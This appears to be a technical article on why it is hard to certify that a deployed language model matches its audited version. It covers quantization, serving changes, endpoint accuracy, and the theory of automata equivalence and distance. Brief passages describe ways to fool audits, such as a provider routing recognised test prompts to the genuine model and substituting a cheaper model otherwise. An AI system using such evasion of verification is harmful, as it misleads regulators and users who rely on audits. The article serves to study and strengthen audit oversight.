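# Computational limits on certifying that a deployed AI model matches the audited one

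## Why a deployed model can differ from the audited one, and what "the same" can mean

An audit's findings apply to the audited model, meaning the specific weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model computes), software and settings that the auditors tested. The deployed model is the model and serving configuration that users reach. Companies often change some of these components before the public uses the model. They compress the weights to save money, train the model a little more, or rewrite the instructions that it receives with every request. A regulator who relies on the audit needs evidence that the two models still behave alike, and theorems about computation and sampling show that there are limits on how strong that evidence can be and how easily anyone can get it.

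Evaluators might test a language model at full precision, with each weight stored in 16 bits. The company then quantizes the model, storing its weights in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. At 4 bits, each stored number can take only 16 values. A few weeks later, engineers briefly train the model further to fix a fault that users reported. They then serve it through an API, which lets customers' programs send text to the model and receive text back. Customers see the same model name throughout, and the evaluation report uses that name too.

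Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 with the weights to follow by 27 July, illustrates part of this problem. Around the release, the UK's Artificial Intelligence Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking abilities and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By the autumn, many companies were selling access to the model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares twelve of these commercial endpoints with a reference copy that the testing firm ran itself from the official weights. Ten matched the reference within statistical error and two fell below it. Across six open-weight models, 24 of 103 endpoints fell below their references. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents,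 so it doesn't show whether the government bodies' findings on hacking hold for the two weaker Kimi K3 endpoints.

### What changes between the audit and use

The deployed weights may differ from the audited ones from the start, because developers save snapshots during training and keep variants of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It states that its results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted; some outside evaluators tested other iterations. After release, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes the weights again, and quantization rounds them. A provider can also replace the model altogether. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider who bills for a large model but quietly runs a smaller one from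 the same family, or one from another family. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) also includes watermarks, which are statistical patterns in word choice that let a provider later recognise its own output.

Serving software can change a model's outputs even when the weights stay the same. Many serving engines use prefix caching, which stores intermediate results for an opening passage shared by several requests and reuses them. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran eighty multi-step tasks with the cache on and off, keeping the model, random seed, settings and order of requests fixed. Switching the cache on changed the course of 36.2% of the episodes at 16-bit precision and 75.0% at 4-bit. With the cache off, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical in all 800 episodes. Aggregate accuracy did not change, but caching can still prevent someone from reproducing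 a particular answer.

A deployed model can also differ from the audited one in the instructions and settings around it. A system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's own, and decoding settings control how the software picks each word and when it stops. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding product in March and April 2026, none of which affected the API or the inference layer beneath it. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that line, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users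 reported.

Limits on output length can do more damage than that. For the model GLM-5.3 Flash, Artificial Analysis found two endpoints that cut off answers at about 32,000 tokens, and about half of their answers to a hard science test reached the limit. These endpoints scored 22.3% and 28.5%, against 55.4% for the reference. All three endpoints that served the same model with 4-bit weights matched the 8-bit reference within error on these accuracy tests, but what quantization does to other behaviour needs its own evidence.

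Filters and routing sit outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.8, a different model, answers queries to Fable 5 on some topics, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This complicated testing for outside evaluators. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the coding product recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to learn which model had answered, while the API simply refused the same flagged request. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that this is still true of the November versions. A provider's safeguards are an even weaker guide to how an open-weight model is used because, as CAISI observed in its assessment of GLM-5.2, people who host such a model themselves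 can circumvent them. Routing also goes wrong by accident. InfoQ (2025) reported on three bugs, in routing logic, infrastructure and compilation, that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 with no intended change to any model.

### From next words to whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and draws a token at random. A setting named temperature controls the conversion: at low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring tokens. One special token ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer y = y₁y₂…yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

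P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

With its settings fixed, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. For example, if it begins its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and then stops with probability 0.9, the complete answer "Yes" has probability 0.54. No auditor can list all these probabilities. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues note, and users often ask for 250 tokens at a time. There are about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible answers of that length.

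Since the 1960s theorists have studied a much simpler device that also assigns a probability to every word: the probabilistic automaton, a finite-state machine with random transitions. A "word" here is any string of letters. When the machine generates words, its usual name is labelled Markov chain, or hidden Markov model if observers see the letters and not the states. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, describes how it runs: from its current state the chain picks a transition at random, outputs the letter on it, moves to the next state and repeats until it draws an end-of-word symbol. (Kiefer keeps the name "probabilistic automaton" for machines that read a word and accept it with some probability. The broad sense covers both.)

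For example, a drawing can have two circles, 1 and 2, with circle 1 as the start. An arrow marked "a, ½" runs from 1 to 2, another with the same label runs back, and each circle has an exit marked "stop, ½". The empty word then has probability ½, the word a has ½ · ½ = ¼, and aa has ⅛.

The automaton remembers only which circle it is in, whereas a language model takes account of all the text so far. But if the length of the text is limited, the number of possible texts is finite, and the language model could in principle be drawn as a chain with one circle for each text. This is why theorems about automata are relevant to language models. However, an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of circles may still be far too slow when there are 10¹²⁷⁷ of them.

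### Four claims of sameness

Somebody who maintains that the deployed model is "the same" as the audited one may mean any of four things.

The strictest meaning of "the same" is that the weights and code are identical, bit for bit. A quantized version of an audited model cannot meet this standard because quantization changes the weights, so its publisher might instead offer to show that the compressed file was produced from the audited weights by a stated procedure. In practice, the records needed to show this are missing. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 198 popular quantized releases, none could be independently verified bit for bit from its recorded inputs. Identical files do not guarantee identical behaviour either, as Fable and Mythos illustrate. Even the hidden state of a cache affects behaviour. When Patodiya restored that state exactly, the cached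 and uncached runs each became repeatable but still disagreed with each other on 14 of 40 items.

Two models are equivalent if they give every output exactly the same probability for every input, even if their files differ. For example, the two-circle machine is equivalent to a single circle with a loop marked "a, ½" and an exit marked "stop, ½". If circle 2 is changed to stop with probability 0.6 and continue with 0.4, the probability of the word a rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The word a is then a counterexample word, an output to which the two models give different probabilities, and one such word is enough to refute equivalence.

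A change that small may not matter to anyone, which is the reason for a third claim, distance at most ε. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models P and Q give to any one set W of outputs:

d(P, Q) = max over W of |P(W) − Q(W)| = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

where the sum runs over all words w. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only for equivalent models. In the altered drawing the distance is 0.05, because a is the only word whose probability went up. The tolerance ε is the largest distance at which two models still count as matching. Kiefer points out what a bound on the distance buys: someone who has checked one model knows the probability of any event in the other to within that bound. For safety this is less generous than it sounds. Suppose the audited model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in a thousand tries, and ε is 0.01.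 The deployed model may then do so eleven times in a thousand and still match. Rare harms need a very small ε.

Each prompt has its own distance, so an auditor can use the largest distance or the average over the prompts that people are likely to send. If a deployed model differs completely from the audited one on one prompt in a million and agrees everywhere else, the average distance is one in a million and the largest is 1.

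The weakest of the four claims is that testers found no difference on the prompts they tried. Artificial Analysis counts an endpoint as in line with its reference if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes 100. These intervals extend about 4.3 points on either side on average, so a service that had lost two points of accuracy would usually pass. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, which is one of the attacks Cai and colleagues consider.

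An exact certificate is a proof that the two models are equivalent, and an approximate certificate is a proof that the distance between them is at most ε. A statistical certificate is a conclusion drawn from samples, with a stated probability of being wrong.

All of these claims require first deciding which settings may vary. Users may legitimately change the temperature, for example, and this doesn't count as substituting the model. The permitted configurations are the serving choices (temperature, precision, default prompt and so on) under which a deployed model still counts as the audited one. Some researchers define this set very broadly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity as its family and number of parameters, and treats precision as a variant within that identity. That definition suits a customer who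 wants to know whether they are getting the expensive model, but not a regulator who worries that reduced precision has weakened a model's refusals.

### What the auditor can see, and how a test can err

An auditor with white-box access can read a model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. With the weights of both models, an auditor can compute the probability each assigns to any chosen answer and try to prove that the models match. An inspector inside the company might have both sets of weights, but a file on the inspector's disk is not by itself evidence about the file on the company's servers.

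More often the auditor has the weights of the audited model and an API to the deployed one. Artificial Analysis was in this position, which is normal for open-weight models. To its callers, a deployed model is usually "a name behind an API" (*Forty Questions*, 2026), so the auditor compares exact numbers from the weights with samples from the API. For closed models, outsiders seldom have more than two APIs and must compare samples with samples. Gao and colleagues suggest that one of the two can be the same service at an earlier date, in which case the comparison tests whether the service has changed.

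Some APIs return text along with log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Of eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, seven returned log probabilities for at least one token at each step and four returned none.

A test on samples has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags a deployed model that matches the audited one, and a power, which is how often it flags one that does not. A low false-alarm rate is not enough, since a test that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero. The usual practice, which Gao and colleagues follow, is to fix the false-alarm rate at 5% and look for the test with the most power. Power depends on the size of the difference and the number of samples. Suppose an auditor draws 100 words from the original two-circle chain and 100 from the altered one, and compares how often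 the word "a" turns up. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this test detects the alteration about one time in eight. To detect it four times in five, the auditor needs roughly 1,250 words from each chain, even if they already know which word to count.

### How hard a computation can be

An auditor with both sets of weights might be able to compute whether the models match instead of relying on samples. Whether this is realistic depends on how quickly the amount of computation grows with the size of the models, and complexity theory classifies problems by this growth. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class. Most researchers expect that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Hardness describes the worst case, so a particular pair of models may still be easy to compare.

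| Term | Meaning | For an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size | Doubling the model multiplies the work by at most a roughly constant factor, so the check is often feasible |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | If "do they differ?" is in NP, every mismatch has short evidence, though finding it may take a vast search |
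| coNP | Every "no" has such a proof | If "are they the same?" is in coNP, a mismatch has a short proof and a match may have none |
| #P | The task is to count solutions, where NP asks only whether one exists | The auditor may have to add up contributions from exponentially many outputs |
| PSPACE | Memory grows polynomially, while time may grow exponentially | The check may fit on a computer and still never finish |
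| EXPSPACE | Memory may grow exponentially | The hardest problems here provably have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every case correctly, given any amount of time | The auditor must restrict the kind of model or settle for a weaker claim |

NP and coNP differ only in whether "yes" or "no" answers have short proofs. This matters in an audit because the two sides need to prove different answers. To show that the models differ, a whistleblower may need only one input on which their outputs differ, but a provider can't use any single output to prove that the models match.

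## Deciding whether two probabilistic automata are exactly equivalent

An auditor who can read the transition probabilities of two probabilistic automata can decide in polynomial time whether they are equivalent. Even a one-state automaton can output infinitely many words, so comparing the automata word by word cannot prove equivalence. Linear algebra reduces the comparison to a few words, chosen so that if the automata give each of these the same probability, they do so for every word. With exact arithmetic, the check never errs, and it produces either a proof of equivalence or a word whose probability differs between the two automata.

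In *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, Kiefer (2020) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. A polynomial-time algorithm follows from that paper, but Schützenberger did not write one out, and textbooks from 1971 and 1974 still gave an exponential-time method. Wen-Guey Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time algorithm in 1992, and later authors made it faster.

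### Why a few words settle all the others

Suppose the two machines have n₁ and n₂ states. The auditor treats them as one machine with n₁ + n₂ states and, for any word w, computes a difference vector v(w) with one entry per state. For a state of the first machine, the entry is the probability that the machine outputs w and is then in that state. For a state of the second machine, the entry is the negative of the corresponding probability for that machine.

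Multiplying each entry of v(w) by the probability that its state stops, and adding up the results, gives the gap D(w) = P₁(w) − P₂(w) between the probabilities that the two machines give to w. In matrix form,

D(a₁a₂…aₖ) = α · M(a₁) · M(a₂) · … · M(aₖ) · η

where α is the difference vector of the empty word, the matrix M(a) holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while outputting the letter a, and η lists the stopping probabilities. The machines are equivalent if D(w) = 0 for every word.

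To lengthen a word by one letter, the auditor multiplies its difference vector by one more matrix. The method depends on this step being linear. Suppose v(w) is a linear combination of vectors the auditor already has, say 2·v(u) − v(x). Then v(wa) is 2·v(ua) − v(xa), and the same holds for every longer continuation. If no word beginning with u or x reveals a mismatch, then no word beginning with w does either, so the auditor can skip every word that begins with w.

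The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Keep the empty word and its difference vector.
2. Extend each kept word by each letter of the alphabet and compute the new vector.
3. If the new vector is a combination of the kept ones (if it lies in their "span"), discard the word. Otherwise keep it.
4. When no extensions remain, compute D for every kept word.

A set of vectors with n₁ + n₂ entries each can have at most n₁ + n₂ members if none is a combination of the others, so the algorithm stops after keeping at most n₁ + n₂ words. If D is 0 for all the kept words, it is 0 for every combination of their vectors, and therefore for every word. Any kept word for which D is not 0 is a counterexample to equivalence.

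This also limits the length of a shortest counterexample word. The algorithm only extends words it has kept, so every prefix of a kept word is also kept. A kept word of length k therefore accounts for k + 1 vectors, so k is at most n₁ + n₂ − 1. Two automata that agree on every word up to that length agree on all words.

For two machines with 50 states each and a two-letter alphabet, the textbook method of the 1970s would check every word of up to 99 letters, about 10³⁰ in total. The algorithm computes about 200 vectors and keeps at most 100. In general, the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the alphabet times (n₁ + n₂)³, whereas Tzeng's version needed the fourth power of n₁ + n₂. Storing the kept vectors in triangular form lowers the power because testing whether a new vector lies in their span then takes fewer operations.

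### Machines A and B

Machine A has one state. It outputs "a" with probability ½ and otherwise stops, like the single circle of the previous section. Machine B has two states and starts in s:

| From state | outputs a, goes to s | outputs a, goes to t | stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| t | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The joined machine has three states, so each difference vector has three entries, in the order A, s, t. The vectors for the shortest words are

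v(empty) = (1, −1, 0)

v(a) = (½, −¼, −¼)

v(aa) = (¼, −3/16, −1/16)

v(a) is not a multiple of v(empty), so the algorithm keeps both. But v(aa) = ⅛·v(empty) + ¼·v(a), so the algorithm discards aa. The alphabet has only one letter, so no words remain to extend. Every state stops with probability ½, so D is half the sum of a vector's entries. That sum is 0 for both v(empty) and v(a), so A and B are equivalent.

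In this case a person could have seen the answer at once, because both states of B stop with probability ½, so it doesn't matter which one the machine is in. Other cases are less obvious. In *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata*, Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2013) compared two short programs that raise and lower a counter at random. The first runs two loops in succession, and the second, which is more efficient, flips a coin and runs only one of them. A related equivalence check proved that both programs leave the counter with exactly the same distribution. An engineer who sped up a deployed system in this way could prove that its behaviour had not changed.

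For finite automata, a match has a short proof, just as a mismatch does. For A and B, the proof consists of v(empty), v(a) and the equation for v(aa). Anyone who has the two tables of probabilities can confirm that the start vector is on the list, that every one-letter extension is a combination of vectors on the list, and that D is 0 for each vector on the list.

Now suppose that someone stores the probabilities of state t less precisely, so that t outputs "a" with probability 0.49 and stops with 0.51. Machine A still gives the word "a" probability 0.25. The rounded B gives it

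¼ · ½ + ¼ · 0.51 = 0.2525

and "a" is a counterexample word, so the machines are no longer equivalent. How far apart the two machines now are is a question about distance, which, as Kiefer showed in 2018, is much harder to answer in general.

The auditor's own arithmetic needs the same care, because the theorem assumes exact fractions. If the software rounds, it can't test exactly whether a vector lies in the span of the others. It can only check whether the part outside the span is small enough to ignore, and someone has to choose the threshold. Kiefer's notes recommend keeping the stored vectors at right angles to each other for better numerical stability. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, so a floating-point check gives good evidence of equivalence but not an exact certificate.

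### Nearby questions that are harder

A probabilistic automaton reads a word and accepts it with some probability. The word could stand for a prompt, and acceptance for a refusal to answer. An auditor can decide in polynomial time whether two such automata refuse every prompt equally often, which is unusually easy for a question about all words. A regulator might only need to know that the deployed automaton refuses every prompt at least as often as the audited one. This claim is weaker, and arguably the one that matters for safety, but no algorithm can decide it for all pairs of automata. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) points out that this holds even when the number of states is fixed.

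Equivalence is easier to decide for probabilistic automata than for nondeterministic ones, which accept a word if at least one path through the machine accepts it. According to *Game Characterization of Probabilistic Bisimilarity, and Applications to Pushdown Automata* (2017), deciding whether two nondeterministic automata accept the same words is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The linear algebra works for probabilistic automata because the probabilities of different paths add up, whereas the "at least one path" condition is not additive in this way. If the value of a word is instead the largest sum of weights along any single path, equivalence is undecidable.

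### A faster test with random numbers

Kiefer and colleagues replaced the search for kept words with a single calculation on random numbers. They combine the gaps D(w) into one polynomial F, which has a variable for each letter in each position and one term for each word shorter than n₁ + n₂ letters. The term for "ab", for example, is D(ab) times the variable for "a" in position 1 times the variable for "b" in position 2. By the length limit above, F is the zero polynomial exactly when the machines are equivalent.

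Testing whether a polynomial is zero is called polynomial identity testing. The usual approach is to substitute random numbers for the variables. The zero polynomial always gives 0, but a nonzero one occasionally does too. With n = n₁ + n₂ and random whole numbers between 1 and K·n, the chance that a nonzero polynomial gives 0 is at most 1/K. F has exponentially many terms when the alphabet has two or more letters, but the program doesn't need to write them out. It goes through the positions in order, and at each one it multiplies each letter's matrix by its random number, adds the results, and multiplies a vector by the sum. The running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions.

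For A and the rounded B there is one letter, hence one variable per position, and the gaps are D(a) = −0.0025 and D(aa) = 0.000625. So

F = −0.0025·x₁ + 0.000625·x₁x₂ = 0.000625 · x₁ · (x₂ − 4)

The test misses the mismatch only if x₂ is 4. With numbers drawn from 1 to 300 (K = 100), the chance of this is 1 in 300, within the guaranteed limit of 1 in 100. The published program always detects the mismatch in this example because it tests each word length separately, and at length 1 it computes −0.0025·x₁, which is never 0.

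The test is always right when it reports that the machines differ, and it wrongly reports that they are equivalent with probability at most 1/K. This error does not come from sampling the machines' outputs, and it is much easier to reduce than the error of a statistical certificate, because the auditor can choose a larger K or repeat the run. Two independent runs with K = 1,000 leave at most a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting equivalence. The auditor still needs white-box access to both machines.

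When the machines differ, the program can find a counterexample from the same run. It has found a length for which the total over all words is not 0. That total is the sum of one part for each possible first letter, so at least one part is not 0. The program picks a letter whose part is not 0 and does the same for each later position until the word is complete. In a set of case studies, the randomised program was faster than the deterministic ones.

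#### Parallel computers

The problem is also in NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of parallel processors can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size. In the 1990s, Tzeng found a deterministic parallel algorithm that computes the sum of D(w)² over all short words directly, using a formula with powers of one large matrix. This sum is 0 only if every D(w) is 0. The algorithm does far more total work than the sequential one and gives no counterexample.

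The randomised test needs many fewer processors, but it builds its counterexample letter by letter, which is hard to do in parallel. Kiefer and colleagues therefore designed a second randomised algorithm. It gives each letter in each position a random weight, so that with probability at least ½ exactly one counterexample word has the lowest total weight. To test whether a letter occurs at a given position in that word, the algorithm raises the letter's weight there by 1 and checks whether the minimum changes. It can do this for all letters and positions at once, but it has to calculate with polynomials instead of plain numbers, so it is slower in practice. When Kiefer wrote the 2020 notes, nobody knew a deterministic algorithm in NC that finds counterexamples.

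Černý and Seppelt (2025), in *Homomorphism Indistinguishability, Multiplicity Automata Equivalence, and Polynomial Identity Testing*, proved that deciding equivalence for automata whose transition weights can be any fractions, including negative ones, is exactly as hard as deciding whether a square integer matrix has determinant 0. The corresponding complexity class is C₌L, which lies inside NC. Computation therefore doesn't prevent an auditor from certifying exact equivalence between machines whose states the auditor can list.

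#### A case study with encryption keys

Kiefer and colleagues used equivalence checks to look for a security leak in RSA, a widely used encryption method. In some implementations, decryption time depends on the private key, so an attacker who sends chosen messages and measures the times can work out the key. The researchers modelled a toy version with four-bit keys and arithmetic modulo 10, in which a multiplication takes one or two units of time depending on its result. They attached these times to the automata's transitions and compared the automata for different keys. If the automata for two keys are equivalent, every message produces the same distribution of running times under both, so an attacker cannot tell the keys apart by timing decryption.

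In plain RSA, an attacker could sort the 16 four-bit keys into nine groups. Randomising the message before decryption reduced this to seven groups, and randomising the exponent reduced it to four, so randomising the exponent is the better defence in this model.

A stronger equivalence test compares the automata's use of resources, such as time, as well as their words. If the number of kinds of resource is not fixed, the algorithms of Schützenberger and Tzeng no longer run in polynomial time, but a randomised algorithm still does. An auditor who counted response times as part of a model's behaviour would need this stronger test.

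### Machines with a stack

A finite automaton can't match brackets when there is no limit on how deeply they nest, because it would have to keep track of how many are open. A pushdown automaton can, because it has a stack, a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top. Theorists use probabilistic pushdown automata to model random grammars and programs whose procedures call themselves.

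Equivalence is best understood for visibly pushdown automata, in which the input letter alone determines what happens to the stack. For example, an opening bracket always adds a symbol and a closing bracket always removes one. Kiefer and colleagues proved that deciding equivalence for these machines is exactly as hard as polynomial identity testing in its general form, where the polynomial is given as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Randomised algorithms solve this problem in polynomial time. Černý and Seppelt note that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm would have far-reaching consequences for complexity theory. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic released a proof in November 2026 that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, requires circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial.

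The stack also means that two differing machines may have no short counterexample. The hardness proof turns a circuit into a machine that accepts a single word, whose length roughly doubles with each layer of multiplications. Two such machines can differ only on that word, so a mismatch between two fairly small machines may show up only in a word far too long to write down. For finite automata, n₁ + n₂ − 1 letters always suffice to reveal a difference.

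Much less is known about machines that can choose what to do with the stack. According to *Game Characterization of Probabilistic Bisimilarity, and Applications to Pushdown Automata*, it was unknown in 2017 whether equivalence is decidable for probabilistic pushdown automata, even those that read a letter at every step. A similar question is whether two context-free grammars, the rule systems that correspond to these machines, derive every word in the same number of ways. *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (2014) lists this as decidable only for particular classes of grammar. *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (Balaji, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) gives better complexity bounds for one restricted case, in which every word consists of a fixed sequence of blocks, each repeated any number of times.

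### When equivalence survives small changes

Rounding one state of B was enough to destroy its equivalence to A. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues asked in September 2026 which equivalences survive such changes. They compare two starting states in one labelled Markov chain, which can consist of two separate machines placed side by side. They let the transition probabilities vary but allow no new transitions. Two states are universally equivalent if they remain equivalent under every such change, however large.

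If two states remain equivalent whenever each probability changes by at most some fixed amount, however small, then they remain equivalent under all changes that add no transitions. Whether a pair has this robustness therefore depends only on the graph (the states, their labels and the transitions between them), not on the probabilities.

The reason is again linearity. Suppose a state can move to p or to q, and p and q give different probabilities to some word. Shifting a little probability from q to p changes the probability that the first state gives to the longer word. The change equals the size of the shift times the difference between p's and q's probabilities for the shorter word, so it is nonzero however small the shift is. If a large change can break an equivalence, an arbitrarily small one can too. In machine B, raising t's stopping probability by δ adds δ/4 to the probability of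 the word "a". This is the 0.0025 found above when δ = 0.01, and it would be 0.000025 when δ = 0.0001.

Equivalence between two states is robust to small changes in the probabilities in only two cases. Either all paths from the two states produce the same labels until they meet in a common state at the same moment, after which they can't differ, or both states produce the same single sequence of labels with certainty. Two separate machines share no states, so their equivalence is robust only if both always output the same fixed sequence. If their output is at all random, some arbitrarily small change in the probabilities makes them differ.

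Fatmi and colleagues also studied the opposite question, whether at least one choice of probabilities makes two starting points equivalent. They distinguish between starting in a single state and starting in a random state drawn from a given distribution. Their complexity results are these:

| Question | Complexity | A problem of the same difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent under every choice of probabilities (single states or distributions) | NL-complete | Is there a path from one point to another in a directed graph? |
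| Equivalent under at least one choice (single states) | NP-complete | Can a given logical formula be true? |
| Equivalent under at least one choice (distributions) | ∃ℝ-complete | Do given polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers? |

Problems in NL need very little memory and can be solved in polynomial time, so an auditor can quickly check whether an equivalence is robust. Deciding whether some choice of probabilities could make two machines match is much harder, and it would be of little use in an audit because it gives no evidence about the deployed machine's actual probabilities.

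Within a single chain, robust equivalence is common. The researchers built their algorithm into PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic systems. They ran it on 151 benchmark models with up to 14 million states to shrink each model by merging states that behave alike. In half of the cases, the result was identical to that of the standard method, which relies on the exact probabilities. Shared states make this possible and could also help with a patched system. If the audited and deployed versions differ only in an internal step before a shared component, and that step takes equally long and outputs the same thing in both, then rounding the component changes both versions alike and they stay equivalent.

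#### What this implies for rounded weights

Quantization normally produces a separate copy of a model with different numbers. If the theorem carried over directly, we could not rely on a proof that two models are equivalent at full precision after one of them was rounded. A new proof would have to start from the rounded numbers, and it would usually fail. This is a strong reason to ask for equivalence within a tolerance instead of exact equivalence when the deployed model is quantized.

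The analogy is limited because the theorem guarantees only that some small change breaks the equivalence. For example, machine B would remain equivalent to A if s went to itself with probability 0.3 and to t with probability 0.2, since both states would still stop with probability ½. The theorem also applies to machines in which each state's probabilities can vary independently of every other state's. Quantization rounds the weights of a neural network, and a single weight affects the probabilities of many next tokens together. Rounding can produce only a small, unusual subset of the changes the theorem allows, and in principle all of them could preserve equivalence.

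The theorem does not cover changes that add transitions, and loosening a decoding setting can add them. Some settings remove all but the most likely tokens, so loosening one makes outputs possible that had probability 0 before. Fatmi and colleagues give examples of states that are equivalent under every change to the existing transitions but can behave quite differently after a new one is added.

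Finally, all these algorithms work from a list of states, which nobody could write out for a language model. Researchers have to use two language models' weights and layers to study whether they are equivalent.

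## Computing the distance between two probabilistic automata

Rounding one state of machine B made it no longer equivalent to machine A, although the two still behave almost alike. The total variation distance measures how much their behavior differs, but it is much harder to compute than equivalence is to check. When a machine's states are hidden, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the distance is within a given tolerance. Algorithms can still approximate the distance, and in some useful cases they can do so quickly.

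### What a bound on the distance transfers

If the distance is at most ε, the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two models. An event is any set of outputs, such as all refusals or all answers that contain a working exploit. Unlike benchmark scores, the bound therefore covers events that nobody measured in the audit. If a grader gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1, the two models' average marks also differ by at most ε. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give this as one reason to measure total variation distance.

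*On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Feng, Liu and Liu, 2023) describes the distance in terms of a guessing game. A player sees one output and guesses which of two models produced it. The best strategy is to name the model that gives this output the higher probability. If both models are equally likely beforehand, that guess is right with probability ½ + d/2, where d is the distance. At a distance of 0.01, the player is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

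Two models this hard to tell apart can still differ a great deal in how often they cause a rare harm, so ε has to be much smaller than the audited rate of that harm. To keep a rate of 0.1% from rising by more than a tenth, ε can be at most 0.01%. The audit's uncertainty adds to ε. If testers saw no harmful answer in 3,000 tries, the audited rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and an ε of 1% allows a deployed rate of up to about 1.1%.

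The bound also applies to only one answer at a time. Someone who collects 100 independent answers may find it much easier to tell the two models apart, because the distance between their batches can be almost 100 times as large. If ε = 0.001 for a single answer, the distance can reach 0.095 for the batch.

### How differences build up over a long answer

A single answer is itself a long series of random draws, so small differences per token can add up in the same way. Engineers usually measure these differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

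KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln(P(w) / Q(w))

which comes in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. As Price and colleagues explain, it is popular largely because it adds up: the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Total variation distance has no such rule.

Two standard inequalities bound the distance d in terms of the KL divergence: d ≤ √(KL/2) and d ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). If the models differ by 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence over a 500-token answer is 5 nats. The first inequality then gives a bound of 1.58, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1, and the second gives 0.997, which is little better. To certify ε = 0.01 for the whole answer with the first inequality, an auditor would need a divergence of at most 0.0000004 nats per token.

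A simple example illustrates why the inequalities' pessimism is warranted. Two machines output a fixed number of letters, each a or b. The first chooses "a" with probability 0.50 for each letter and the second with probability 0.57, a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats per letter.

| Letters | KL divergence (nats) | Better of the two bounds | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.070 | 0.07 |
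| 50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 0.996 | 0.88 |

After 500 letters, anyone who counts the a's can usually tell which machine produced them.

KL divergence can also make two models look further apart than they are. If the deployed model never gives an answer that the audited model gives once in a thousand tries, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while the distance may be only 0.001. Price and colleagues note that a harmless-looking change can make the divergence infinite, such as sampling from the 20 most likely tokens instead of the 30 most likely. An auditor can avoid this by bounding the distance at each token. The distance between whole answers is at most the sum of the average distances at each token, so 500 tokens at 0.00002 each give at most 0.01.

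### Machine A and the rounded machine B

The distance between A and the rounded B can be worked out by hand. Both give the empty word probability ½. The rounded B gives the word "a" probability 0.2525, against 0.25 in A, a gain of 0.0025. It gives aa 0.000625 less than A does, aaa 0.000475 less, and every longer word less as well. Each machine's probabilities add up to 1, so these losses must total 0.0025. The distance is the total gain, which comes entirely from "a", so it is 0.0025.

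This was easy because only one word gained probability. In general, the distance adds up the absolute values |D(w)|, so an auditor has to know which machine gives the higher probability to each of infinitely many words. The equivalence check doesn't require this information because it relies on D(w) being linear in the difference vectors, whereas |D(w)| is not.

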